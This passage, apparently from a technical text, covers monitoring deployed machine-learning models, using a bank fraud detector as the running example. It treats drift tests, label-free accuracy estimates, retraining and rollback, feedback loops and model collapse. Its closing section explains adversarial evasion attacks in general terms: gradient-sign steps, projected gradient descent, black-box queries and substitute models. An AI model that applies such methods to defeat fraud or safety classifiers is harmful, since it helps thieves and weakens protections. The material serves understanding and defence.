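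Checking the same growing dataset repeatedly causes a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The test kept to that rate when they checked the data once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after every new case. Bonferroni corrections fixed this but made the tests much weaker, because they don't account for the overlap in data between successive checks.

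Test martingales avoid this difficulty. A test martingale is a running total that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, as long as nothing has changed, has an expected next value equal to its present value. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that this total M ever becomes large:

P(M ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

A gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the bank raises an alarm only when the total reaches 100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often it checks.

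Suppose half of all normal payments score above a certain value. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. For each new payment, it multiplies the total by 1.2 if the score is above that value and by 0.8 if it is below. These multipliers average 1, so the expected total stays at 1 as long as half the payments score above the value. If that share rises to 60%, the total typically grows by about 2% per payment and reaches 100 after about 230 payments.

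The bank won't know the exact distribution of normal cases, so conformal martingales rank how unusual each case is among all the cases so far. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the method to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then every rank is equally likely and the monitor can bet against that. Payments at 3 a.m. differ from payments at noon, so an ordinary day already breaks the assumption. The bank would need to compare payments from similar hours and days so that the monitor doesn't respond to the usual change from day to night.

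A long quiet period can also delay detection. In the example, the total typically shrinks by about 2% per payment while nothing is wrong, so after 10,000 normal payments it would need more than 10,000 changed ones to recover and reach 100. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that a plain conformal martingale can have a detection delay proportional to the length of the quiet period.

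The usual remedy is to restart the total at 1 when it gets too low. This generally replaces the guarantee about ever raising a false alarm with one about how often false alarms occur on average. To average at most one false alarm a month, the bank would set the alarm level at 30 million, the number of payments in a month. The monitor would still need only about 850 changed payments to reach that level, because the total grows exponentially. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixture of restarts, which is more sensitive to later changes and keeps the original guarantee.

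### Harmless shifts

An alarm can be statistically correct and still waste engineers' time, because a shift in the data doesn't always reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a circle around each object, then tested it on photographs taken from the other half. Their shift detector correctly found that the two sets differed, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop.

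They even found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion, but the shift did not noticeably harm the classifier.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for harm, which they define as a rise in the error rate beyond a tolerance the operator chooses, such as five percentage points. The operator first calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate. As labels arrive, the monitor calculates a lower limit on the current error rate that stays valid however often anyone checks it. It raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. In one experiment, they altered handwritten digits in several ways. Only shifting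 the digits sideways consistently harmed the network, though to a person this looks like the mildest change.

This test needs labels, though they can arrive late. The version for gradually changing data uses the average error since monitoring began, so older results can dilute a recent rise in errors, as they do in DDM. If the bank missed 20% of frauds for 90 days and then 40%, the average would take another 39 days to exceed 26%, even with perfect measurements. Starting a new test at regular intervals solves this, but again allows occasional false alarms.

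### Estimating accuracy without labels

The model's confidence offers a way to estimate harm before any labels arrive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works like this:

1. Measure the model's error rate on old labelled cases. Suppose it gets 800 of 10,000 wrong, or 8%.
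2. Find the confidence level that exactly 8% of those cases fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.62. If 1,300 of 10,000 do, the estimated error rate is 13%.

The 800 least confident cases can differ from the 800 that the model got wrong, as long as the number of cases below the confidence threshold keeps matching the number of errors as the inputs change. Across many image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

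Other methods predict individual errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, uses these predictions in place of true errors and calibrates the alarm threshold to limit false alarms. The predictions don't have to be perfect. Its experiments cover several kinds of shift.

The bank needs to estimate the fraud detector's recall, because accuracy stays above 99.8% even on a bad day. If the detector's scores are calibrated, the bank can add them up to estimate the number of frauds. The 2,000 flagged payments have an average score of 0.40, so about 800 should be fraudulent. The other 998,000 average about 0.0002, so about 200 of them should be fraudulent. The estimated recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which matches the true recall.

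Now the thieves switch to supermarket purchases, and flags fall from 2,000 to 1,800 a day. If average scores within the flagged and unflagged groups stay the same, the estimate becomes 720 frauds caught and 200 missed, a recall of 78%, while the true recall is 60%. The estimate is too high because the detector gives the new frauds low scores, so they add little to the estimated number missed.

The bank would notice the drop in flags, but it could explain the drop in at least three ways:

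| Explanation | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud has become less common (label shift) | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| Suspicious-looking payments have become less common (covariate shift) | 720 | 200 | 78% |
| Thieves are imitating supermarket shoppers (concept drift) | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Looking at the inputs more closely might rule out some explanations, but in general it can't establish how accurate the model is. The same payments could occur in two worlds, with 200 supermarket purchases honest in one and fraudulent in the other. The model would give the same outputs in both, so any method without labels must give the same estimate of accuracy. The true accuracies differ, so the estimate is wrong in at least one world. More unlabelled data won't help, because it would also be the same in both.

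Garg and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels, and of the new distribution of inputs, isn't enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy. This also requires an assumption that fixes how likely each label now is for each input. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the old data covers all the new inputs, and label shift is another, but the two can give different answers from the same data. Operators should therefore be more suspicious of a method that doesn't appear to make an assumption than of one that states it, as *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) does in its title.

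*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a simulation on credit-risk data in which only the labels changed. Every label-free measure, including PSI, stayed identical to its baseline in every period, as it had to, because none of these measures uses labels. A bank therefore can't rule out this kind of change just because its label-free measures show no warnings.

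### Designing a monitoring plan

The bank needs several measurements with different delays:

| Measurement | Typical delay | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and scores, compared with similar hours in earlier weeks | Hours | Broken feeds and large changes in customers' behaviour | Fraud that looks like ordinary shopping |
| Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of flags | One or two days | A fall in precision | Missed frauds |
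| Cardholders' answers about a sample of unflagged payments | A few days | New kinds of missed fraud | Fraud in groups too thinly sampled |
| Frauds that cardholders report within a week | A week | A rise in missed frauds | Charges that cardholders overlook |
| Confirmed labels | 60 days | Most losses of recall and precision | Frauds with wrong labels |

The quickly labelled samples are worth collecting because they are the only early evidence about P(*y*|*x*). Checking 200 random flags a day would measure precision to within about seven percentage points. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose the most suspicious flags will overestimate precision.

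Missed frauds are harder to sample because they are rare. Among 20,000 random unflagged payments, the bank would expect about four frauds before the thieves changed tactics and eight afterwards, which is a weak signal for one day. It can do better by dividing payments into groups. Suppose it texts the cardholders behind 500 small supermarket purchases a day and all of them answer. The expected number of frauds in this group would rise from 0.5 to 5.4 after the change in tactics. An alarm set at four or more frauds would have about a 79% chance of going off on the first day of the change, and about a 0.2% chance on a normal day.

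Texting 500 people in each of 40 such groups would also take 20,000 messages a day. If every group normally had the same low fraud rate, the bank would get a false alarm about once every two weeks. Many cardholders won't answer, and a thief who controls the cardholder's phone will say the payment was genuine. The bank can allow for some of this by comparing each group's answers with that group's earlier answers.

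Rabanser and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy by labelling the examples that a second classifier was most confident were new. They found that this took a hundred to a thousand times fewer labelled examples than the total sample. The method works well for investigating a visible shift, but it would probably miss the supermarket frauds, which look like ordinary purchases. The bank should therefore spend part of its labelling budget on payments that don't look unusual.

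The bank should also compare early fraud reports with the number it received within a week in earlier periods, rather than with the total eventually confirmed. If cardholders normally report 30% of missed frauds within a week, a day with 200 missed frauds produces 60 early reports, and a day with 400 would produce 120. This comparison can still understate a rise in missed frauds, because small supermarket charges may take longer to attract attention than the frauds they replaced.

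Results by group also matter once confirmed labels arrive. If recall fell from 80% to 30% in a region with 2% of all fraud, overall recall would drop by only one percentage point. The bank should choose most of its groups, such as regions, merchant types and payment sizes, in advance and include them all when it calculates its false-alarm rate, because someone who searches enough groups after the fact will find one that looks bad by chance.

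Before relying on the plan, the bank can test it on old labelled payments, much as Cerqueira and colleagues tested their detectors. It could replace 200 frauds a day that the detector used to catch with supermarket frauds that it misses, then measure how long each monitor takes to respond. Unlike Cerqueira and colleagues, the bank should keep the payments in their original order, because weekends and Christmas are likely to cause many of the false alarms.

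## Retraining, rollback and feedback loops

Once an alarm or new labels show that a model has got worse, the operator has to update it. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | Needs new labels | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Yes | Predictable cost | Reacts late to sudden change |
| Retraining on an alarm | Yes | Less work while nothing changes | False alarms and missed changes |
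| Online learning, which adjusts the model after each labelled case | Yes | Uses each label as soon as it arrives | Untested updates go straight into service |
| Test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model using unlabelled inputs | No | Doesn't wait for labels | The model trains on its own mistakes |

### How often to retrain

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of staleness, meaning the extra errors that come from keeping an old model. Suppose the fraud detector's recall falls by one percentage point for every month it goes without retraining, and each missed fraud costs the bank $100. In the first month the bank misses an average of 5 extra frauds a day, which costs $15,000. If it retrains every *k* months and each retraining costs $15,000, its average monthly cost is:

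15,000/*k* + 15,000·*k*

This is lowest at *k* = 1, so monthly retraining is the right choice. If each retraining cost $60,000, the best interval would be two months.

A bank doesn't know in advance how fast its model will lose accuracy. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts the accuracy of both the current model and its possible replacements, often from only 10 to 20 past models. The method had lower total costs than earlier ones on seven datasets. Drift detectors worked well as triggers for retraining when it was cheap, but triggered it far too often when it was expensive.

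### Schedules, alarms and online learning

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated 10,000-case streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. This was the average accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
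|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When ADWIN raised an alarm | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The threshold policy often used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change. ADWIN missed most gradual changes. The schedule always had about half its retrainings left when the change came. This was partly luck, because Dasari put the change in the middle.

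*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports the opposite result from a simulation, in which retraining in response to errors gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of retrainings than a fixed schedule did. Alarms are more useful when errors are a clear signal and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. Card fraud is a hard case, and when Dasari tried ADWIN on a public dataset of card payments, false alarms used up all the retrainings in 51 of 54 configurations. The inputs had shifted substantially, but the model's performance hadn't consistently got worse.

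In other runs, Dasari's model also learned from each label right after making its prediction. Its accuracy after the change was about 77% under every retraining policy, including no retraining. The model was a simple linear one and its labels arrived without delay, so the result may not hold for large networks or delayed labels.

The fraud detector would gain less from online learning because its labels take 60 days to arrive. In the supermarket example, online learning could start responding up to 30 days sooner than monthly retraining, which would prevent at most 6,000 missed frauds. But a broken feed or a batch of false labels would affect live decisions before anyone had tested the updated model. A compromise is to update the model daily but release each update only after it passes a fixed set of tests.

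### Predicting the next model

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested on several tasks whether an operator could avoid waiting for labels by predicting how a model's parameters will change. They first measured how much worse a model performs without updates, using a language model trained on news from January 2012. On later months, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was about 30% higher than that of a model updated monthly.

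The researchers then extended the recent trend in each parameter. If a parameter had risen from 0.50 to 0.53, for example, the next value might be 0.56. They also tried averaging past models. These are the average accuracies on later years:

| Task | Latest model | Average of past models | Extrapolated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits, male or female | 92.6% | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| News headlines, by topic | 70.6% | 68.8% | 66.3% |
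| Titles of scientific papers, by subject | 47.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Satellite images, by land use | 32.3% | 28.6% | 12.5% |

Keeping the latest model was best on all four tasks. Extrapolation failed partly because the parameters didn't move steadily in one direction. When Madaan and colleagues used later data to find the best step size for news summaries, it was often less than one and sometimes negative. A negative step moves the parameters back towards their earlier values. Their largest model had 770 million parameters, so the study doesn't rule out better results with much larger ones. But no method can predict arbitrary changes, and an operator who relies on extrapolation assumes that the recent trend will continue.

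### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation avoids the wait for labels by training on the model's own predictions. Tent, an influential method for image classifiers, adjusts some of the network's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of answer *k*. A prediction of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent lowers entropy, so it makes the model more confident. This helps if the model's predictions are mostly right, but it also strengthens the wrong ones, which are then used in the next update.

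Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than the usual benchmark. Each image had two kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, which changed gradually. They said that a model had collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | Easy images | Medium | Hard |
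|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which also keeps parameters near their original values | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with regular resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the shorter benchmark, ETA had reached 43.8%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, with no sign of a problem. EATA avoided collapse here but not with a different type of network, where it scored 38.5% on medium images, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

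RDumb restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The resets limit how long errors can build up. They lose little accuracy because ETA adapts to a new corruption within about 12,500 images.

Later researchers have tried to improve on fixed resets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) proposed PeTTA, which changes how it adapts when the model seems to be approaching collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposed resetting only the layers nearest the output when predictions become concentrated on a few classes. Adding this method to a strong existing one raised accuracy on hard images to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for regular full resets and 6.0% for PeTTA.

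In their own tests, Lim and colleagues measured EATA's accuracy on hard images at 0.8%, which counts as collapse, while Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% with the same method and type of network. So an operator can't assume that a method will be stable just because it was stable in someone else's test.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined another common safeguard. Here a "student" network learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's:

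new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

After 1,000 updates, the original parameters still make up 37% of the teacher. After 10,000, they make up less than 0.01%, so the student's errors have replaced the teacher's original knowledge. In one experiment that repeated a sequence of corrupted images 20 times, accuracy averaged 7.9% with the moving teacher, 31.3% with a fixed teacher, and 18.0% without adaptation. A slower-moving teacher can do better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions but fall well below it over 100.

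Test-time adaptation would probably be a bad idea for the fraud detector, because making the model more confident would push the supermarket frauds' low scores even lower.

### Forgetting and changed answers

Training a model on new data can make it worse at things it used to do well, because the model uses the same parameters for old and new cases. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, if a bank updates its fraud detector using only the newest labels, the model may lose what it learned about Christmas fraud the previous winter. Thieves can exploit this by returning to a tactic the model has forgotten.

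The simplest remedy is to include some older payments in every retraining. Another is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. Preserving old knowledge can make it harder to learn what has changed. In tests by Madaan and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation did about as well as the latest ordinary model on future portraits and headlines, but worse on scientific papers (43.2% against 47.3%) and much worse on satellite images (18.0% against 32.3%).

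A new version can also give different answers without being more accurate. Suppose the old and new fraud detectors each make 1,400 mistakes a day, and 1,000 of these are the same. The new one corrects 400 old mistakes and makes 400 new ones, so 800 payments get a different decision and the error rate stays the same. Engineers call the 400 new mistakes negative flips. They can do more harm than the corrections do good, because a customer whose monthly payment has always gone through will notice when the bank blocks it.

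Predictions can flip between versions even when the data has barely changed. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and these can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers in borderline cases. Starting from the previous version's parameters usually reduces the number of flips, as does penalising the new model for errors on examples the old one got right. The bank should compare the two versions payment by payment before release, because their total error rates would not show any of the 800 changes.

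### Releasing a new version in stages

Shadow running is the safest way to try a new version on live data. The new model scores every payment, but the old one still makes the decisions. Within hours, the bank can see whether the new model crashes, responds too slowly or flags far more payments than expected. But a shadow test can't show how customers and thieves would react to the new model's decisions.

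The next stage is to let the new model decide a small, random share of payments. It's better to choose cards at random than individual payments, so that each customer deals with only one version. A release to 1% of payments covers about 10 frauds a day. After ten days, the standard error of a recall of 80% is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 4 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points. Larger releases give more precise results but do more damage if the model is bad:

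| Share of payments | Frauds in ten days | Margin on recall | Extra frauds missed if recall is really 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ±8 points | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 200 |
| 100% | 10,000 | ±0.8 points | 2,000 |

The bank also has to wait 60 days for the labels, so a ten-day trial gives its full result on day 70. By then, a bank that retrains monthly would have two newer versions ready. Dasari found a similar bottleneck in the simulations. When training and release took slightly longer than the interval between retrainings, the system skipped every second retraining.

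A small release is therefore mainly useful for catching obvious failures. If the new version handles 1% of payments, the bank expects about 20 flags a day. More than 40 in a day would be very unlikely by chance alone, so the bank could automatically withdraw the new version if that happens. To judge recall, it can use the faster, less complete labels described in the previous section, then check them against the confirmed labels later. It can also keep every old version and score newly labelled payments with all of them, provided that none of the versions trained on those payments.

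Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick only if the bank has kept everything that version needs, including the model file, feature calculations and flagging threshold. If the new release changed the format of stored card histories, for instance, the old model may not be able to read them. Engineers should practise rolling back before they need to do it.

Rolling back to an old version of a model doesn't undo the decisions the new version has already made. It also doesn't remove bad data, so if false labels caused the problem, the next retraining will cause it again. If the world has changed since the old version was trained, that version may be worse than the faulty new one, and fixed rules may be a better fallback.

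### When the model controls its own labels

In the fraud example so far, every payment eventually gets a true label. But if the bank blocks all 2,000 payments it flags each day, it can't find out for certain which 800 were fraudulent. Some cardholders will call to complain, but the bank can't assume that every blocked payment without a complaint was fraudulent.

Both obvious ways to handle blocked payments are bad. If the bank leaves them out of the training data, the only frauds left are the 200 a day that the detector missed. The next model would have no recent examples of the frauds that the current one catches, and might start letting them through. If the bank labels every blocked payment as fraud, 1,200 of the 2,200 payments labeled as fraud each day are legitimate, and the next model learns to repeat those mistakes. The detector's measured precision would also be 100%, however many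 legitimate payments it blocked.

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the data it later trains on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) studies a well-known case. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, but officers record more crime where they patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and past records show 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. If the software sends the only patrol to the district with more records each day, and the patrol records one incident a day, the totals after 100 days will be 111 and 10. The second district would never get a patrol, even if it had more crime.

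Ensign and colleagues proved that feedback loops arise in a mathematical model of predictive policing systems. Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop but can't remove it. They also showed how to change the data going into the software, without altering the software itself, so that it learns the true crime rates. The data has to account for how often police visited each district, so police must sometimes visit every district.

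The bank can do the same by letting through a random 1% of flagged payments. This gives it 20 labels a day, about 8 for frauds and 12 for legitimate payments. Letting those 8 frauds succeed lowers recall from 80% to 79.2%. In a month, the bank gets 600 labels, enough to measure precision to within about 4 percentage points.

Each of these payments stands for 100 flagged ones, so the bank gives it a weight of 100 in training and testing. The 8 frauds then represent all 800, and recall can be estimated as 800/(800 + 200) = 80%. To reduce the cost, the bank could let through 2% of small flagged payments and 0.2% of large ones, with weights of 50 and 500. It should make the random choice once per card. If it made a new choice for every payment, a thief who tried the same blocked card 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through.

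### When repeated retraining settles down

Even with perfect labels, a model can change the behaviour it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose a property website predicts house prices, and sellers partly base their prices on its predictions. In thousands of dollars:

average price = 100 + 0.5 × predicted price

If the site predicts 160, houses sell for 180 on average. After retraining, it predicts 180, and they sell for 190. The next predictions are 190, 195 and 197.5, each half as far from 200 as the one before. 200 is a stable point because the prediction matches the price it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. But if sellers responded with a factor of 1.1 instead of 0.5, a prediction of 160 would lead to a price of 276, then about 404 after retraining, and prices would keep rising without limit.

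Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

- **ε (sensitivity)** is how much the data changes when the model's parameters change by one unit. In the house-price example it is 0.5.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A high γ means the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, so there is one clear best model.
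- **β (joint smoothness)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. A high β means a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

For half the squared prediction error, γ and β are both 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. A response of 0.5 is therefore safe, while 1.1 is not. Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

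The result has limited use for neural networks, whose loss usually isn't strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. In real systems, it helps that some of the data doesn't respond to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data is always unaffected, the condition weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If 60% of sellers ignored the website, a response of 1.1 among the others would be safe, because 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44. But outside changes can still move the stable point, so the model may have to keep adjusting to it.

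Repeated retraining can settle on a stable but bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which it reliably leads to the worst possible one. In a less extreme case, suppose the fraud detector blocks most payments to a foreign travel site, and honest customers stop using their cards there. Thieves keep trying, so almost all the remaining attempts are fraudulent, and the data for each retraining supports blocking them. The bank would have to block fewer payments for a while to find out whether honest customers would come back.

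### Training on generated data

A similar loop arises when developers train generative models on text or images that earlier models produced. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way over several generations get worse, and their output resembles the original data less and less. This is also called "model collapse", although it differs from the collapse that Press and colleagues measured.

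When models train on text written by earlier models, rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each new model trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces the phrase at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that its 1,000 sentences won't include it. The next model then can't learn the phrase, and neither can any model after it.

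This example assumes that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original real data and add the generated data to it. The rare phrase here would still be in the original sentences, so every new model could learn it.

Avoiding collapse doesn't make generated data as good as real data. If each of nine generations adds as much generated data as there was real data at the start, only a tenth of the total is real. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add new real data in every generation. This also helps with drift, since an archive of human writing from 2020 preserves rare phrases but contains nothing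 about later events. Both remedies require developers to know which data is real, and that gets harder as people publish more unlabelled generated text.

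## How evasion attacks work

In the supermarket example, thieves found a weakness in the fraud detector by trial and error. A more systematic attacker can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An evasion attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

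maximise L(f(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ in Δ

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its true label, *f* the model, δ the change and Δ the set of changes the attacker can make. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the true label. If the detector assigns an 80% probability of fraud to a fraudulent payment, the loss is 0.22. If a thief lowers that probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30.

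Without a limit on Δ, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be correct. Image researchers usually allow only changes too small to affect what a person sees, such as changing each pixel's value by at most ε. In fraud detection, however, investigators look at only a few suspicious payments, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA*, so a thief's changes have to get past the automatic checks but don't have to be inconspicuous to people.

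### Why small changes are enough

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker moves every input by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 moves add 1.0. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the formula used earlier for fraud, this increase can raise a probability from 38% to 62%.

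Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03, because their total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still be easy to attack. The attack's effect also depends on how many inputs the attacker can change. Changing only 10 would shift the score by 0.01.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that if an attacker moves *n* inputs by ε each and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score shifts by ε*mn*. They tested it on a simple linear model that told handwritten threes from sevens. Moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (black), raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

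### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights linking its inputs to its output, but an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate a local equivalent. This is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, moves every input by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

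*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With ε = 0.25, this attack made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1, the error rate on small colour photographs was 87%.

The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. The loss might rise for the first 0.02 of a move and then start to fall, in which case a single step of 0.05 goes too far. The iterated form of the attack deals with this by taking smaller steps:

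1. Calculate the gradient at the current input.
2. Move a short distance, such as 0.01, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any input is now more than 0.05 from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, using a new gradient each time.

Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attacker is performing gradient ascent. "Projected" refers to step 3. Attackers often run it from several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck at a point where no small step helps.

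Some models, such as the decision trees often used to detect fraud, have no useful gradient because their output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, therefore tests tree-based models mainly with black-box attacks.

### Attacking without the parameters

If the system returns a score, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input value slightly and measuring how the score changes. Doing this for 1,000 input values, one at a time, would take about 1,000 queries for every step. More efficient methods change many values at once, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

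If the system returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that gets the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original input, keeping only the moves that preserve the wrong answer. The result is an input close to the original but just across the boundary between the two decisions.

These methods work much better against an online service that answers unlimited queries than against a card fraud detector, where every query is an attempted theft. If an attack took 500 attempts, the bank refused 80% of them and the thief lost a card with each refusal, he would need about 400 cards. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds that feedback may come late and that the detector treats each card differently according to its history, so a thief learns less from each attempt.

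An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model on similar data, attacking it with full knowledge of its parameters, and using the results against the target. This works only if the attack transfers. In the linear example, suppose the target also has weights of ±0.02 and 75% of them have the same sign as the substitute's. Then 750 of the attacker's moves help and 250 hurt, for a total shift of 0.5, half the shift on the substitute. If only 50% matched, as they would by chance, the shift would be zero.

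Transfer between real networks is also often partial. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a differently trained network, then gave them to their original type of network. It got 40.9% wrong, compared with 89.4% of digits altered specifically for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that attributes successful transfer mainly to the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. A thief also needs suitable data to train a substitute, and Lunghi and colleagues consider labelled fraud data hard to obtain.

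### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that accurate models are easy to mislead because of their local linearity. In their account, engineers design networks to behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train, so many small changes add up much as they do in the linear example. Their evidence was that a one-step attack based on this assumption works well and that simple linear models have the same weakness.

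*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered copy would lie on the same piece, but they did not. The network's behaviour was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for the strict version, but neighbouring pieces can slope in similar directions, so small changes can still add up across many of them.

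Another explanation is that models use patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice or use. For example, if cat photographs tend to have a faint texture that dog photographs lack, a network trained only for accuracy will use the texture, and an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog to get it classified as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images so that a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled each image with that answer. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the true labels of unaltered images. This also helps explain transfer, since models trained on similar data can learn the same patterns. The experiment doesn't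 show that every adversarial example works this way.

A third explanation comes from high-dimensional geometry. If cases have 1,000 independent features, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random cases are typically about 45 units apart. If a model gets 0.1% of these cases wrong, a theorem about the normal distribution implies that at least half of all cases lie within 3.1 units of a mistake, however the mistakes are arranged. A change of 3.1 units, spread evenly across the features, alters each one by only about 0.1.

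The theorem is correct, but its assumptions don't fit real data well, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. With only 10 independent features, two random cases would typically be 4.5 units apart, and 3.1 would no longer be a small distance. Geometry also can't fully explain vulnerability, because training affects it even when the number of inputs stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their network's error on digits altered by the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such digits in its training.

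The three explanations are compatible. Useful but unfamiliar patterns could explain what a model is sensitive to, near-linearity could explain how small changes to those patterns add up, and geometry could explain why an input is rarely far from one that the model gets wrong.

### What a fraudster can change

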